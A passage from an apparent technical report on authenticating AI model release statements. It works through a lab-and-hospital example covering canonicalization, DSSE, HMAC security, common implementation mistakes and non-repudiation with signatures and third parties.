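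Northlake's statement is written in JSON, a text format that marks clearly where each field begins and ends but allows the same data to be written in many ways. Adding a space or reordering the fields keeps the meaning but changes the bytes, and therefore the tag. If a hospital database reads the statement and writes it out with the fields in a different order, verification will fail even though nobody has tampered with it.

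One solution is *canonicalization*, in which both sides convert the data to a single agreed form before they compute anything. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form for JSON, also known as RFC 8785. A software package named *JSON Canonicalization* summarises the main rules:

- Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects.
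- Leave the order of lists unchanged.
- Write text and numbers as JavaScript would.

Northlake can still send the statement in its original layout, because each side computes on its own canonical copy. The scheme is an informational RFC from the independent stream, not an internet standard.

JavaScript keeps about 16 significant digits of a number, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Duddu and colleagues avoid this rounding by storing decimal numbers as text, and Northlake could do the same with test scores.

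A disadvantage of canonicalization is that the hospital has to parse the statement before it knows who sent it, which exposes the parser to any attacker. DSSE avoids this by authenticating the exact bytes that the sender transmits, together with a label for their type. The formula for this *pre-authentication encoding* (PAE) is:

```
PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type
                  + SP + LEN(body) + SP + body
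```

Here + joins two pieces, SP is a single space and LEN is the length in bytes, written as a decimal number without leading zeros. If Northlake's statement were 600 bytes long and used the in-toto format, Northlake would sign:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 600 {...}
```

Because the lengths fix where the label and the body end, different combinations of label and body always produce different bytes. Sigstore's *package dsse* uses the same formula. DSSE is a format for signatures, but Northlake could also compute an HMAC tag over these bytes.

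The label prevents an attacker from presenting one kind of record as another if it is specific. The *DSSE Protocol* advises against general labels such as `application/json`, because two applications could read the same JSON differently. Under the protocol, the verifier checks the signature, rejects unknown types and only then parses the body.

The gate must also parse the same bytes that it checked. If it extracted the body from the envelope a second time, an attacker could send an envelope with two bodies, one genuine and one forged. The gate might then check the signature on the genuine body but parse the forged one.

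A DSSE signature covers the body but not the layout of the envelope around it. A hub could rewrite the envelope with different spacing without invalidating the signature. But if e1 is the digest of the evaluator's whole envelope file, the rewritten file won't match e1. Northlake and the hub should therefore store signed reports exactly as they arrived.

The hospital never has to reconstruct the statement, because Northlake sends it. Canonicalization is still necessary for values that different people compute independently, such as R, and CoSAI recommends a canonical form for the manifest.

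### Evidence that must stay confidential

Anyone who has a file's digest can test guesses about the file's contents, even though the digest doesn't directly reveal them. Suppose Northlake publishes e1 but keeps the evaluation report private. The report follows a public template in which only the score varies, from 0.0 to 100.0. An outsider can hash all 1,001 possible reports in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches e1. A longer report is no safer if the outsider knows the rest of the text.

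A *salt*, a random value joined to the front of the report before hashing, prevents this:

```
e1 = SHA-256(salt ‖ report)
```

With a 32-byte salt, an outsider who guesses the correct score can't confirm it without also guessing the right salt out of 2^256 possibilities. Northlake gives the hospital the report and the salt privately, and the hospital uses them to recompute e1. Northlake can't later substitute a different report, because it would have to find a report and salt that produce the same digest.

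The salt needs a fixed length, so that nobody can move the boundary between it and the report. It must also stay secret from everyone who isn't allowed to read the report, unlike the salts in password databases, which are usually stored next to the hashes. The simplest method is for the evaluator to add a new random value to each report as an extra field before signing it. Ordinary software can then hash the file. The entry in the statement still reveals that the report exists and who wrote it.

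Sharif's draft overlooks this. It proposes that a model's operator sign every answer, and the signed data includes a plain SHA-256 hash of the user's prompt. Someone who obtains a stored answer with its signature and the other signed fields can try likely prompts until the signature verifies. This may not take long if the prompt was a short question about a named patient. The signed data also includes a random number for each request, but in a separate field, so the same prompt always produces the same hash.

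### How existing formats carry evidence

| Format | How it identifies the model | Evidence it carries |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | Digest, with an optional name | Anything that a predicate type defines |
| SLSA provenance | As in in-toto | How the producer built the model, and from what |
| Laminator | Hash of the model file | Test score and hash of the test set |
| Sharif's draft | Name, version and hash of the weights | Hash of the training-data record |

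Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement consists of a statement type, one or more *subjects* (the things it is about), a *predicate type* and a *predicate* (the content of the claim). Northlake could convert its statement to this format by making triage-7b, with the digest R, the only subject and putting the version, evidence, dates and producer in the predicate.

The hospital would then have to add its own checks. In-toto matches subjects by digest alone, so a general-purpose checker may not compare the name. A subject can also have several digests made with different hash functions, and one match is enough. If a statement listed a SHA-1 digest beside the SHA-256 digest, an insider could exploit the known weakness of SHA-1 to prepare two files that both match. The hospital should therefore accept only SHA-256.

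Using R as the only subject also prevents a checker from accepting a mix of files from different versions. In the OMS format as Red Hat described it in April 2025, every file was a subject, so a checker that looked up files one at a time could accept files from 2.2 and 2.3 together, matching each file to its own version's statement. The OMS software avoids this by comparing the whole list, but a general in-toto tool might not.

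New fields are another risk. In-toto generally requires consumers to ignore fields they don't recognise, which makes the format easy to extend. But if Northlake added an expiry date to an existing predicate type, older checkers that follow this rule would ignore the date and accept expired statements. Northlake should use a new predicate type whenever it adds a field that affects security, because a checker can reject types it doesn't support. Kainan and Hershman put the creation time and creator of their records outside the predicate, where in-toto defines no such fields, so a general checker may ignore both.

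The evaluator can also use in-toto, with R as the subject and the test results as the predicate. The in-toto maintainers offer vetted predicate types for common uses. An evaluation in this form already links to the model, and Northlake completes the two-way binding by listing the evaluation's digest as e1. In-toto can also group attestations in a *bundle*, but each attestation has its own envelope and signature, so someone can remove one without invalidating the others. A bundle therefore can't replace Northlake's list.

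SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds, defines a predicate for provenance. Google's *intoto statement*, part of a software library, shows how this predicate fits into an in-toto statement. According to Koch, the predicate contains the builder, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies. For triage-7b, the dependencies could include the base model and the training data, each with a digest. Northlake could attach this record as a third piece of evidence, but it would not replace the evaluation report, since a well-documented training run can still produce a bad model.

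OMS mainly covers a model's files. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for signed provenance attestations as a goal for future releases of the OMS library.

Laminator's verifier restricts the claims that each test program can be used to make. It identifies a program by the hash of its code and keeps a template of the fields that the program may fill in. A program with a template for accuracy can't be used to make a claim about the origin of the training data. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote these templates into the verifier's code.

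Laminator added at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. The largest model tested was only 59 MB, so the result may not carry over to a model like triage-7b. A separate hardware attestation for every answer added much more time, between 39% and 3,955%, because the small models answered faster than the processor could sign.

Duddu and colleagues therefore also tried signing the answers with an ordinary key, which the processor would attest only once. Their table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%. For the smallest model, the overhead added 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75.

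Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data. Neither in-toto nor OMS provides such a chain ready-made. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and the March 2026 version was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

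The draft has no field for an evaluation report or a malware scan. Its training-data record gives the number of documents flagged in a search for poisoned ones, but not the digest of a report that the hospital could examine. The hash of the weights also does not cover the tokenizer or configuration.

Finally, the draft puts the signatures for its training-data, weight, compression and deployment records inside the JSON records, but does not specify how to remove a signature and encode the rest before checking it. Two programs could both follow the draft and still compute different bytes for the same record, which would make a genuine signature fail.

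## What does a valid HMAC tag prove?

If Northlake and the hospital share a secret key, Northlake can authenticate its statement for triage-7b 2.3 with an HMAC tag that the hospital can check. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997; RFC 2104) defined the method using existing, unmodified hash functions, so that users could easily replace one that turned out to be weak. The paper used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples, while Northlake uses SHA-256.

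The US standards agency NIST (2008) later made HMAC a federal standard, FIPS 198-1. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) carried the specification into a new NIST draft, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, and in 2025 the agency invited comments on withdrawing FIPS 198-1.

### From key to tag

SHA-256 reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and outputs 32 bytes. HMAC runs it twice, each time with a different version of the key in front:

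```
tag = H((K' XOR opad) ‖ H((K' XOR ipad) ‖ M))
```

H is SHA-256, M is the encoded statement, and K' is the key K extended to 64 bytes. The constant ipad is the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, and opad is the byte 0x5C repeated 64 times. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. With a 32-byte key, the computation has five steps:

1. Append 32 zero bytes to K to get K'.
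2. XOR K' with ipad to get the inner key.
3. Hash the inner key followed by M. This gives a 32-byte inner digest.
4. XOR K' with opad to get the outer key.
5. Hash the outer key followed by the inner digest. The output is the 32-byte tag.

If K is longer than 64 bytes, the software hashes it to 32 bytes before padding it.

HMAC takes little more computation than a plain hash. For a 600-byte statement, SHA-256 alone processes ten blocks and HMAC processes thirteen. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that software can process the two key blocks once and reuse the results for every message. Those results must then be protected as carefully as the key, because anyone who has them can compute tags.

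Northlake doesn't need to run HMAC over the 14 GB of model files, because the 600-byte statement already contains their root digest R.

### Why one hash is not enough

A simpler design would use H(K ‖ M), the hash of the key followed by the message, as the tag. With SHA-256, an attacker can extend a message tagged this way and compute a valid tag for the result without knowing the key.

SHA-256 carries a 32-byte internal state from each block to the next, and its output is the state after the last block. Anyone who has the output can therefore continue hashing from there. Suppose K is 32 bytes long and M is 600. SHA-256 adds 72 bytes of padding to fill the eleventh block, and the content of this padding depends only on the total length. An attacker who knows or guesses the length of the key can load the tag as the internal state, hash some extra text X, and obtain a valid tag for this message:

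```
M ‖ padding ‖ X
```

This is a *length-extension attack*. A strict JSON parser would reject the result because of the stray bytes after the closing bracket. But if the statement were a list of lines such as `expires=2026-12-01`, and the parser used the last line with a given name, the attacker could append a later expiry date. DSSE's encoding would also stop the attack, because it puts the body's length before the body, and the extended body would no longer match that length.

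HMAC blocks the attack for any encoding. The attacker sees only the output of the outer hash, so they can't continue the inner one. Continuing the outer hash is useless because its input is always 96 bytes, made up of the outer key and one digest.

Putting the key last, as in H(M ‖ K), prevents length extension but leaves the tag vulnerable to hash collisions. An insider who finds two statements that collide under the hash function can have Northlake tag the harmless one and reuse the tag for the other. The search needs no key, so the insider can run it in private on as many computers as they can afford.

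HMAC hashes the secret inner key before the message, so an attacker can't search for collisions without help from a key holder. With a 128-bit hash such as MD5, the strongest general attack that Krawczyk and colleagues knew of needs about 2^64 genuine tags made with the same key. They estimated that this would take 250,000 years over a link of one gigabit per second. With SHA-256, the attack needs about 2^128 tags.

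### Unforgeability and its proof

Cryptographers define the security of a message authentication code through a game. Someone picks a random key K and keeps it secret. The attacker may request tags on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier tags. To win, the attacker must output a message M and a tag t such that

```
t = HMAC(K, M)   and   M was never among the requests
```

A code is *unforgeable under chosen messages* if no attacker with feasible computing power wins with more than a negligible probability. The definition lets the attacker choose messages because outsiders often influence what a company authenticates. For example, a contributor to triage-7b might propose a harmless tokenizer to get Northlake's tag on the resulting statement. Unforgeability means that this tag, and any number of others, won't help the contributor forge a tag on a new statement.

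The definition doesn't cover replaying an old message with its original tag, because a key holder did tag that message. It also doesn't cover attacks by the hospital or anyone else who has K, because the attacker in the game doesn't have it.

The evidence that HMAC is unforgeable comes from proofs about the *compression function*, the part of SHA-256 that combines the 32-byte state with a 64-byte block to produce the next state. A keyed function is *pseudorandom* if nobody without the key can tell its outputs from random values. If HMAC is pseudorandom, an attacker can only guess the tag on a new message, because the tag looks like 256 fresh random bits.

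An early proof by HMAC's designers assumed that the compression function was pseudorandom and collision-resistant. In 2006, Bellare removed the collision-resistance assumption. Summaries of his result often mention only one remaining assumption, that the compression function is pseudorandom when the state is secret. *When Messages Are Keys* (Backendal, Bellare and colleagues, 2023) lists another for HMAC itself, that the function is also pseudorandom when the secret is in the 64-byte block, even if the attacker sees results for two related secrets. HMAC needs this because it derives the inner and outer keys from the same K'.

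HMAC's security can be proved without assuming collision resistance, which helps explain why the collision attacks that ruined MD5 for signatures did not lead to practical forgeries of HMAC-MD5 tags. This does not justify using MD5 in an attestation, because the digests inside the statement have no key and still need a collision-resistant hash function.

Bellare's proof also covered only keys as long as a full block, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256, whereas most applications use 32-byte keys. This gap remained for 17 years, until Backendal and colleagues proved the result for keys of any sufficient length, under a slightly stronger assumption about related secrets. Nobody has proved that the compression function of SHA-256 meets these assumptions. Cryptographers trust them because years of attempts to break the function have failed.

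### Guessing a tag

An attacker can always try a random tag. If the tag has t bits, the chance that at least one of q different guesses is right is

```
q / 2^t
```

Some applications keep only the leftmost bits of a tag to save space, which makes guessing easier.

| Tag length | Chance for one guess | Chance for a million guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10^77 | 8.6 × 10^-72 |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.9 × 10^-33 |
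| 80 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^-19 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.00023, or about 0.02% |

The attacker can raise the 0.02% chance by continuing to guess. If the hospital's gate checked a thousand guesses per second, the chance of guessing a 32-bit tag would reach 50% in about 25 days. A gate that blocks the sender after a few failures would prevent this.

Krawczyk and colleagues recommend that a truncated tag keep at least half of the hash output and never fewer than 80 bits, which for SHA-256 means at least 128 bits. Truncation can help security slightly because it reveals less about the hash result. But Northlake would save at most 16 bytes on a 14 GB release, so it might as well send the full tag.

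### The exact guarantee

If the tag on Northlake's statement is valid and the key has stayed secret, the hospital can conclude that some holder of the key authenticated exactly these bytes at some time.

A valid tag proves only that a program with access to the key computed it. The hospital also has the key, so the tag can't settle a dispute between the hospital and Northlake. The tag could have been computed this morning or two years ago, since the issue date in the statement is only what the key holder wrote there. The evaluation score may still be wrong, and it's possible that nobody at Northlake read the statement.

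### Keys

Northlake should generate the key with a cryptographic random number generator. Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage keys shorter than the hash output (32 bytes for SHA-256) and note that longer keys add little strength.

A weak key is much worse than a short tag, because an attacker who has one genuine statement and its tag can test guesses at the key on their own computer. Guesses at a tag have to be submitted to the gate, which can count failures. If Northlake used a password of eight lowercase letters as the key, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and an attacker making a billion guesses per second would try them all in three and a half minutes.

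Anyone with a copy of the key can make valid tags, so a leak from the hospital or a backup is as damaging as a leak from Northlake. Krawczyk and colleagues advise changing keys periodically, which limits the harm from an unnoticed leak.

They also argue that breaking an authentication method does not affect information authenticated in the past, whereas breaking an encryption method exposes old secrets. This is true when the recipient checks a message once, on arrival. A hospital that checks a stored statement each time it loads the model is more vulnerable, because an attacker who obtains an old key can write a new statement, backdate it and tag it. The hospital should therefore stop accepting a retired key and ask Northlake to re-tag any current statements with the new key.

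A valid tag can prove less if the key has more than one purpose. Suppose Northlake uses the same key to authenticate download links, and its website tags any filename a user enters. An attacker can enter the text of a fake release statement as a filename and receive a valid tag for it. This doesn't break HMAC, because a key holder did tag those bytes. A type label in the tagged bytes would prevent the attack if every program that used the key added one, but a separate key for each purpose is easier to get right. Northlake can derive these keys from one master key, for instance by using the master key to compute HMAC over the words "release statements".

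HMAC pads short keys with zero bytes, so a short key and the same key with a zero byte appended give the same tag on every message. Backendal and colleagues provide a Python command that demonstrates this with keys of one and two zero bytes. Similarly, a key longer than 64 bytes gives the same tags as its own hash. Dodis, Ristenpart and colleagues (2013) had already described two types of weak key pairs that result from how HMAC handles keys.

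These pairs don't help an attacker who has neither key, but they mean a tag doesn't identify a single key string. If the hospital let producers choose their own keys, one company could register a key under one name and the padded version under another, and the same tag would verify under both entries. The hospital can prevent this by accepting only keys of exactly 32 bytes.

### Mistakes that void the guarantee

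HMAC can be secure while the program around it is not. A gate that treats tags as optional might work like this:

```
if the statement has a tag:
    reject the model if the tag is wrong
load the model
```

If the gate accepts untagged statements, an attacker can bypass the HMAC check by deleting the tag. The gate should therefore reject untagged statements, and this rule must come from the hospital's own configuration because the attacker controls the statement.

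A subtler error is to let the message choose the algorithm. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login credentials, begin with a header that names the algorithm. The value RS256 stands for a public-key signature and HS256 for HMAC with SHA-256. Some software libraries had a single function that took a token and a key, and read the algorithm from the header. A service that expected signatures would pass in its public key. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

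1. Obtain the public key, which is no secret.
2. Write a token with any content and put HS256 in the header.
3. Compute an HMAC tag over the token, using the bytes of the public key as the secret key.

The library would then read HS256, use the public key as an HMAC key and find the tag correct. The token format also allows the value `none`, for tokens with no authentication, and a library that lets an attacker choose `none` has the same flaw as the optional check above.

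A hospital that accepts signatures from one lab and HMAC tags from another could make the same mistake. Including the algorithm field in the tagged data doesn't help, because the attacker computes the tag after changing the field. The gate should instead store the permitted algorithm with each key and use the key only with that algorithm.

The comparison of the two tags can also leak information. Ordinary software often compares strings byte by byte and stops at the first difference, so a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this finds the first byte in at most 256 tries, then the second, and so on. A 32-byte tag then takes at most 8,192 different guesses instead of up to 2^256, although the attacker has to repeat each measurement many times to filter out noise. Programs should use a comparison whose duration doesn't depend on where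 the tags differ, such as the one in Python's standard library:

```
expected = hmac.new(K, M, hashlib.sha256).digest()
valid    = hmac.compare_digest(expected, received)
```

Timing attacks are a greater danger to an online service that anyone can query than to a gate that runs a few times a year inside a hospital. Either program could also leak the expected tag more directly, by printing it in an error message when it rejects a forged statement. Anyone who can read the message then has a valid tag for that statement.

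Finally, the gate must read every field from the tagged statement. If it took the version from a separate database column, an attacker with access to the database could change the version without invalidating the tag.

### Modelstamp, a tool with optional HMAC tags

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that applies HMAC to saved machine-learning models. The library works with pickle and joblib, two Python methods for saving objects. Loading a file saved with either method can run code, so the library checks the file first.

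For each model file, the library writes a second file that Dhekne calls a manifest, though it resembles Northlake's statement more than a list of files. It contains:

- the model file's name, size and SHA-256 digest
- the saving method and the model's Python class
- the Python version, the platform and the versions of installed packages
- the creation time and, optionally, the Git commit
- any notes from the user
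- optionally, an HMAC-SHA256 tag, which the library calls a signature

Modelstamp computes the tag over a fixed JSON form of this information, with sorted fields and no extra spaces. If the user adds a *key identifier*, a short name for the key, the tag also covers this name and the name of the algorithm. The verifier supplies either one key or a table of trusted identifiers and their keys. With a table, the library rejects unknown identifiers and untagged manifests, so an attacker can't bypass the check by removing the tag. A separate function, `inspect()`, reads the manifest without authenticating it, so a program shouldn't base security decisions on its output.

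Dhekne tested eight changes to saved files. The library rejected four and accepted four, as its design predicted.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model file, same manifest | Rejected | The digest doesn't match |
| Altered digest in an untagged manifest, same model file | Rejected | The digest doesn't match |
| Tagged pair replaced by an untagged pair | Rejected | The verifier requires a tag |
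| Replacement tagged with an untrusted key | Rejected | The tag is invalid |
| Model file and untagged manifest replaced together | Accepted | The new digest matches the new file |
| Altered model description in an untagged manifest | Accepted | Nothing authenticates the description |
| Replacement tagged by a holder of the shared key | Accepted | The tag is valid |
| Older tagged pair presented again | Accepted | The old tag is still valid |

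A verifier that requires tags would reject the replaced pair and the altered description, since both involve untagged manifests. The key holder's forgery and the replay would succeed against any tool that relied on HMAC alone.

The eight tests check whether the software conforms to its stated guarantees, and Dhekne warns against reading the results as a detection rate. Modelstamp rejected four of the eight cases, and all eight outcomes matched the predictions, but neither figure estimates its overall accuracy or the share of attacks it would stop. Dhekne chose the cases and derived the expected outcomes from the design, so the tests may miss the same problems the design does. They used simple Python objects instead of real models, and none of them measured timing leaks. Independent testers who tried to break the library would provide stronger evidence.

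Modelstamp also compares the software on the verifier's computer with the versions in the manifest, because a model file can stay the same while the packages that run it change. Dhekne ran 14 tests of this feature. In ten, a package that the library treats as relevant to the model had changed, and the library identified it. In the other four, nothing had changed or only unrelated packages had, and the library reported no relevant change. By default, the library warns about a difference but still loads the model, since a new version may be harmless.

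This comparison would be of limited use for triage-7b. Modelstamp tracks nine packages, mainly for classical machine learning on tabular data. They don't include PyTorch or Transformers, which are commonly used to run language models.

Dhekne also measured verification time, taking the median of three runs after a first run had loaded the file into memory.

Verification took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. Throughput was 311.6 MiB per second for the smallest file and 307.1 MiB per second for the other two.

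Nearly all of the time goes into hashing, so it grows in proportion to the size of the file. At the same speed, triage-7b would take about 43 seconds, which is close to the estimate from *Sentry*'s figures. It would take longer if the hospital had to read the files from a slow disk or over a network. An HMAC tag on the manifest would add no noticeable delay.

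## Why can an HMAC tag not prove authorship to a third party?

Suppose triage-7b 2.3 misjudges a group of emergency patients and several of them come to harm. The hospital shows a judge a statement vouching for this version, with a valid HMAC tag, and says that Northlake sent it. Northlake denies having made the statement. The judge can't check the tag without the key, so the hospital hands over the statement M, the tag t and the key K. The judge can then reason as follows:

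1. HMAC(K, M) equals t, so the tag is valid.
2. Nobody could have guessed t, so someone who had K computed it.
3. Northlake had K, because it makes its tags with K.
4. The hospital also had K, because checking a tag means recomputing it.
5. HMAC gives the same 32 bytes for the same key and message on any computer, so t carries no trace of who ran the program.
6. The judge would therefore see the same M, t and K whichever of the two made the tag.

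In terms of probability, the tag leaves the odds between the two suspects where they were:

```
P(Northlake | t)     P(t | Northlake)     P(Northlake)
----------------  =  ----------------  x  ------------
P(hospital | t)      P(t | hospital)      P(hospital)
```

P(t | Northlake) is the probability that the tag would be t if Northlake had made it. Both this and P(t | hospital) are 1, so the middle fraction is 1. A judge who thought Northlake three times as likely as the hospital to have made the tag before seeing it should think the same afterwards.

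A longer key or a better hash function would not let the tag prove authorship to a third party, because the hospital would still have the key, as the forger did in Dhekne's test of Modelstamp.

The tag does rule out everyone except the two holders of K, provided K never leaked, so the judge can conclude that the hub didn't invent the statement. Upload logs or emails might then settle which of the two holders did, but the judge would be relying on those records rather than on the tag.

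Northlake and the hospital could also dispute which key they share. The hospital could generate a new random key, tag any statement with it and claim that Northlake uses this key. Northlake could deny using the real key. They could prevent both disputes by recording the digest of K in their contract. Once the judge has K, the judge can make tags too, so Northlake and the hospital should retire the key after the case.

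The same problem arises outside court whenever someone passes on another party's statement. The outside evaluator's report reaches the hospital through Northlake. If all three share one key, Northlake can forge the report. If only the evaluator and the hospital share a key, Northlake can't forge the report, but it can't verify it before passing it on either.

### Counting the possible authors

When each pair of parties has its own key, a tag has two possible authors. If Northlake instead shares one key with 50 hospitals, any of the 51 parties could have made the tag. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, reject such a group key for broadcasts to receivers who don't trust each other, because every receiver could impersonate the sender.

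| One producer, 50 verifiers | Group key | Pairwise keys | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret keys | 1, held in 51 places | 50, each held in 2 places | 1, held in 1 place |
| Tags or signatures per statement | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Possible authors, as a judge sees it | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| Possible authors, as one verifier sees it | 50 | 1 | 1 |

These counts assume that nobody has stolen a key. Pairwise keys take Northlake little computing time, and 50 tags take up only 1,600 bytes. Pairwise keys also limit the damage from a break-in at one hospital, since the thief can then forge statements only to that hospital. With a group key, the thief could deceive all the other hospitals.

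The last row of the table shows why a pairwise key is still useful. The hospital knows it didn't make the tag, so Northlake must have. The judge can't reason this way because only the hospital knows that it didn't make the tag. With a group key, the hospital can rule out only itself, which leaves 50 candidates.

"The hospital knows" is a strong assumption for an organisation with many employees. If a dozen administrators can read the key, one of them could tag a false statement and the gate would accept it. The hospital should therefore keep its copy of the key where only the gate can use it.

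The gate also needs to distinguish the hospital's own messages from Northlake's. If the hospital uses the same key to send tagged messages to Northlake, an attacker could return one of them to the gate, which would find a valid tag and attribute the message to Northlake. Using a separate key for each direction prevents this, as does including a sender field in the tagged bytes and having the gate check it.

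### What a signature changes

If Northlake had signed the statement with a private key, the hospital would have had only the public key, which can't make signatures. The judge could check the signature with that public key and conclude that the hospital didn't forge it. In the formula above, P(t | hospital) would fall almost to zero, so the evidence would point overwhelmingly to Northlake. The check would not reveal the private key, so Northlake could keep using it.

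ISO/IEC 13888-1 (2020), the international standard on non-repudiation, requires in its definition of a digital signature that it protect against forgery "e.g. by the recipient", which an HMAC tag does not do.

A hospital that expects to need proof of authorship later should ask which algorithm the producer uses, because even a "JSON Web Signature" can be an HMAC tag (Jones, 2015, *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*).

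### What a signature leaves open

A thief who has Northlake's private key can make signatures identical to Northlake's own, so Northlake can answer the hospital by claiming that somebody stole the key. It could even publish the key after patients were harmed, to make the claim believable. A contract can remove this incentive by holding Northlake responsible for every signature made before it reports a theft, but then the judge has to know when the signature was made.

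The date in the statement doesn't prove when it was signed, because a thief who has the key can backdate a signed statement as easily as a tagged one. Northlake could do the same by signing a safety warning after the accident and dating it the week before. Only a date from somebody else, such as a trusted timestamp, can expose the backdating in either case.

Many companies sign through an automated release job. If twelve Northlake engineers can start that job, the signature shows that the job ran but not who started it. ISO/IEC defines a private key as one that only its owner can use, which is true of Northlake as a company but not of any one engineer. The signature is still enough for the hospital's claim against Northlake. To find out who approved the release, Northlake has to check the job's logs, which may not identify the person if the engineers share a login.

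A signature also doesn't show that anyone received the message. Suppose Northlake signs a notice withdrawing version 2.3, and the hospital says that the notice never arrived. Northlake can prove that it wrote the notice, but to prove that the hospital received it, Northlake needs a receipt signed by the hospital. ISO/IEC therefore treats non-repudiation of origin and of delivery as separate services, and also has services for submitting and transporting a message.

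Finally, the technical property differs from the legal one. Cryptographers say that nobody can feasibly make a valid signature without the private key. A court has to decide whether Northlake is responsible for the statement, which also depends on who had authority to sign, how well Northlake protected the key and what the contract says. A court might hold Northlake to an unsigned email, or release it from a validly signed statement. Northlake can still deny authorship of a signed statement, though the signature makes the denial harder to believe.

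The ISO/IEC standard leaves the arbitration of disputes out of scope and provides for non-repudiation only under a defined policy and within a legal environment. It also notes that evidence "does not necessarily prove the truth or existence of something". A contract can narrow this gap between evidence and proof by naming Northlake's public key and setting a deadline for reporting key theft. The parties could agree in a similar contract that every valid HMAC tag binds Northlake, but the hospital, which also holds the HMAC key, could then bind Northlake to anything.

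### Nonrepudiation of an experiment

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) use "nonrepudiation" in a different sense from the classical one, which they describe as a party's inability to deny later that it sent or received a message. Their term, *experiment nonrepudiation*, means that a tamper-evident record binds reported numbers to a particular run of a program, and that the author can neither alter nor deny the record afterwards.

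The two definitions of non-repudiation differ in who holds the signing key. Under the classical definition, Northlake signs with its own key and then cannot credibly deny making the claim, even if the claim is an invented accuracy of 97%. Keita and Homan want to expose such inventions, so they require an independent service to hold the signing key and forbid the author to have it.

Their tool, K-Veritas, wraps the command that starts an experiment. It records the printed output, digests of the source files and hardware activity, then hashes the whole record and sends only that hash to the service, which signs it. If the evaluator tested triage-7b under K-Veritas and the program printed 71%, the evaluator couldn't change the record to 97% without invalidating the signature. The record also shows how many runs took place under the tool, including failed ones, which would expose an evaluator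 who ran the test five times and reported the best result, unless the other four runs took place outside the tool.

Keita and Homan state the requirement as a formula:

```
Pr[ Verify(R*, s*) = 1  and  R* ≠ R ]  ≤  e_sig + e_hash
```

R is the record of the run that the tool observed. R* and s* are the record and signature that the author presents. The two terms on the right are the probabilities of forging a signature and of finding a hash collision, both practically zero.

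This bound applies to changes made to the record after the run, and it assumes that R was accurate. But the tool runs on the author's own computer, and the service can't inspect the record because it sees only the digest. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system could feed the tool false measurements, and that anyone who stole the service's key could vouch for any result. They argue that the scheme still makes fraud harder, because a cheat would need more than a text editor. That is plausible, but the formula establishes only tamper evidence, not authorship. The signature is the service's, so linking the record to a particular author requires further evidence, such as the service's public ledger.

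The nearest classical counterpart is ISO/IEC's monitoring authority, a trusted third party that watches events and provides evidence about them. A hospital could use both the service's signature, which would support the claim that a test produced 71%, and the evaluator's own signature, which would show that the evaluator stands behind the report.

### A third party that holds the key

Symmetric keys can support non-repudiation if neither Northlake nor the hospital holds the key that produces the evidence. ISO/IEC (2010) standardised this approach in 13888-2, which relies on a trusted third party to prevent "fraudulent repudiation or accusation". Both are possible in the dispute over triage-7b, since Northlake might disown a genuine statement and the hospital might invent one.

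The central device is the *secure envelope*, data protected with a secret key that only the third party knows. A simple scheme of this kind, with a notary as the third party, would work as follows:

1. Northlake logs in to the notary and submits the digest of its statement.
2. The notary computes a tag over the digest, Northlake's name and the time, using its own secret key Z.
3. Northlake sends the statement and the notary's tag to the hospital.
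4. The hospital can't check the tag, so it asks the notary, which recomputes the tag and replies.
5. If a dispute follows, the judge asks the notary the same question.

Neither the hospital nor Northlake has Z, so the hospital can't forge the tag and Northlake can't claim that it lost the key. But everyone must now trust the notary, which could invent a statement in Northlake's name or deny a genuine one. The notary also has to stay in business and keep Z safe for as long as anyone might bring a case. ISO/IEC notes that such a third party usually has to be online. If it isn't, the hospital can't check a new statement.

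For public-key methods, by contrast, ISO/IEC (2020) allows either the end party or a third party to produce the evidence directly.

### A key service that only answers yes or no

A key-management service works similarly. It stores K in protected hardware and uses it to make and check tags. Northlake has permission to request both operations, while the hospital may only submit a statement and a tag and learn whether the tag is valid. Like the gate's error messages, the service's replies must never reveal the correct tag.

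This works even with 50 hospitals and a single key, since none of them can make a tag. But anyone who extracts K can still both make and verify tags. The separation depends on access rules, not HMAC, so a judge must trust the company that runs the service and whoever administers the account.

It matters who that administrator is. If the hospital owns the account, it could give itself permission to make tags, forge a statement, and then withdraw the permission. If Northlake owns the account, it could delete K, and nobody could check its old statements again. An independent administrator with reliable logs avoids both problems, but would have the same role as the notary.

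### Publishing the key later

In *TESLA*, the protocol Perrig and colleagues describe, no third party holds the key. The sender tags a message with a key that nobody else has yet and publishes the key later. Receivers accept the message only if it arrived before the key became public.

The keys form a chain. Suppose Northlake assigns one key to each day of a year. It picks a random K_365 and computes the others backwards with a one-way function F:

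```
K_364 = F(K_365),   K_363 = F(K_364),   ...,   K_0 = F(K_1)
```

Anyone who has K_10 can compute K_9 and all earlier keys, but not K_11. Northlake signs K_0 once, together with the schedule for publishing the others. With a delay of two days, a statement then goes through these steps:

1. On day 10, Northlake tags the statement with a key derived from K_10 and sends it to all 50 hospitals.
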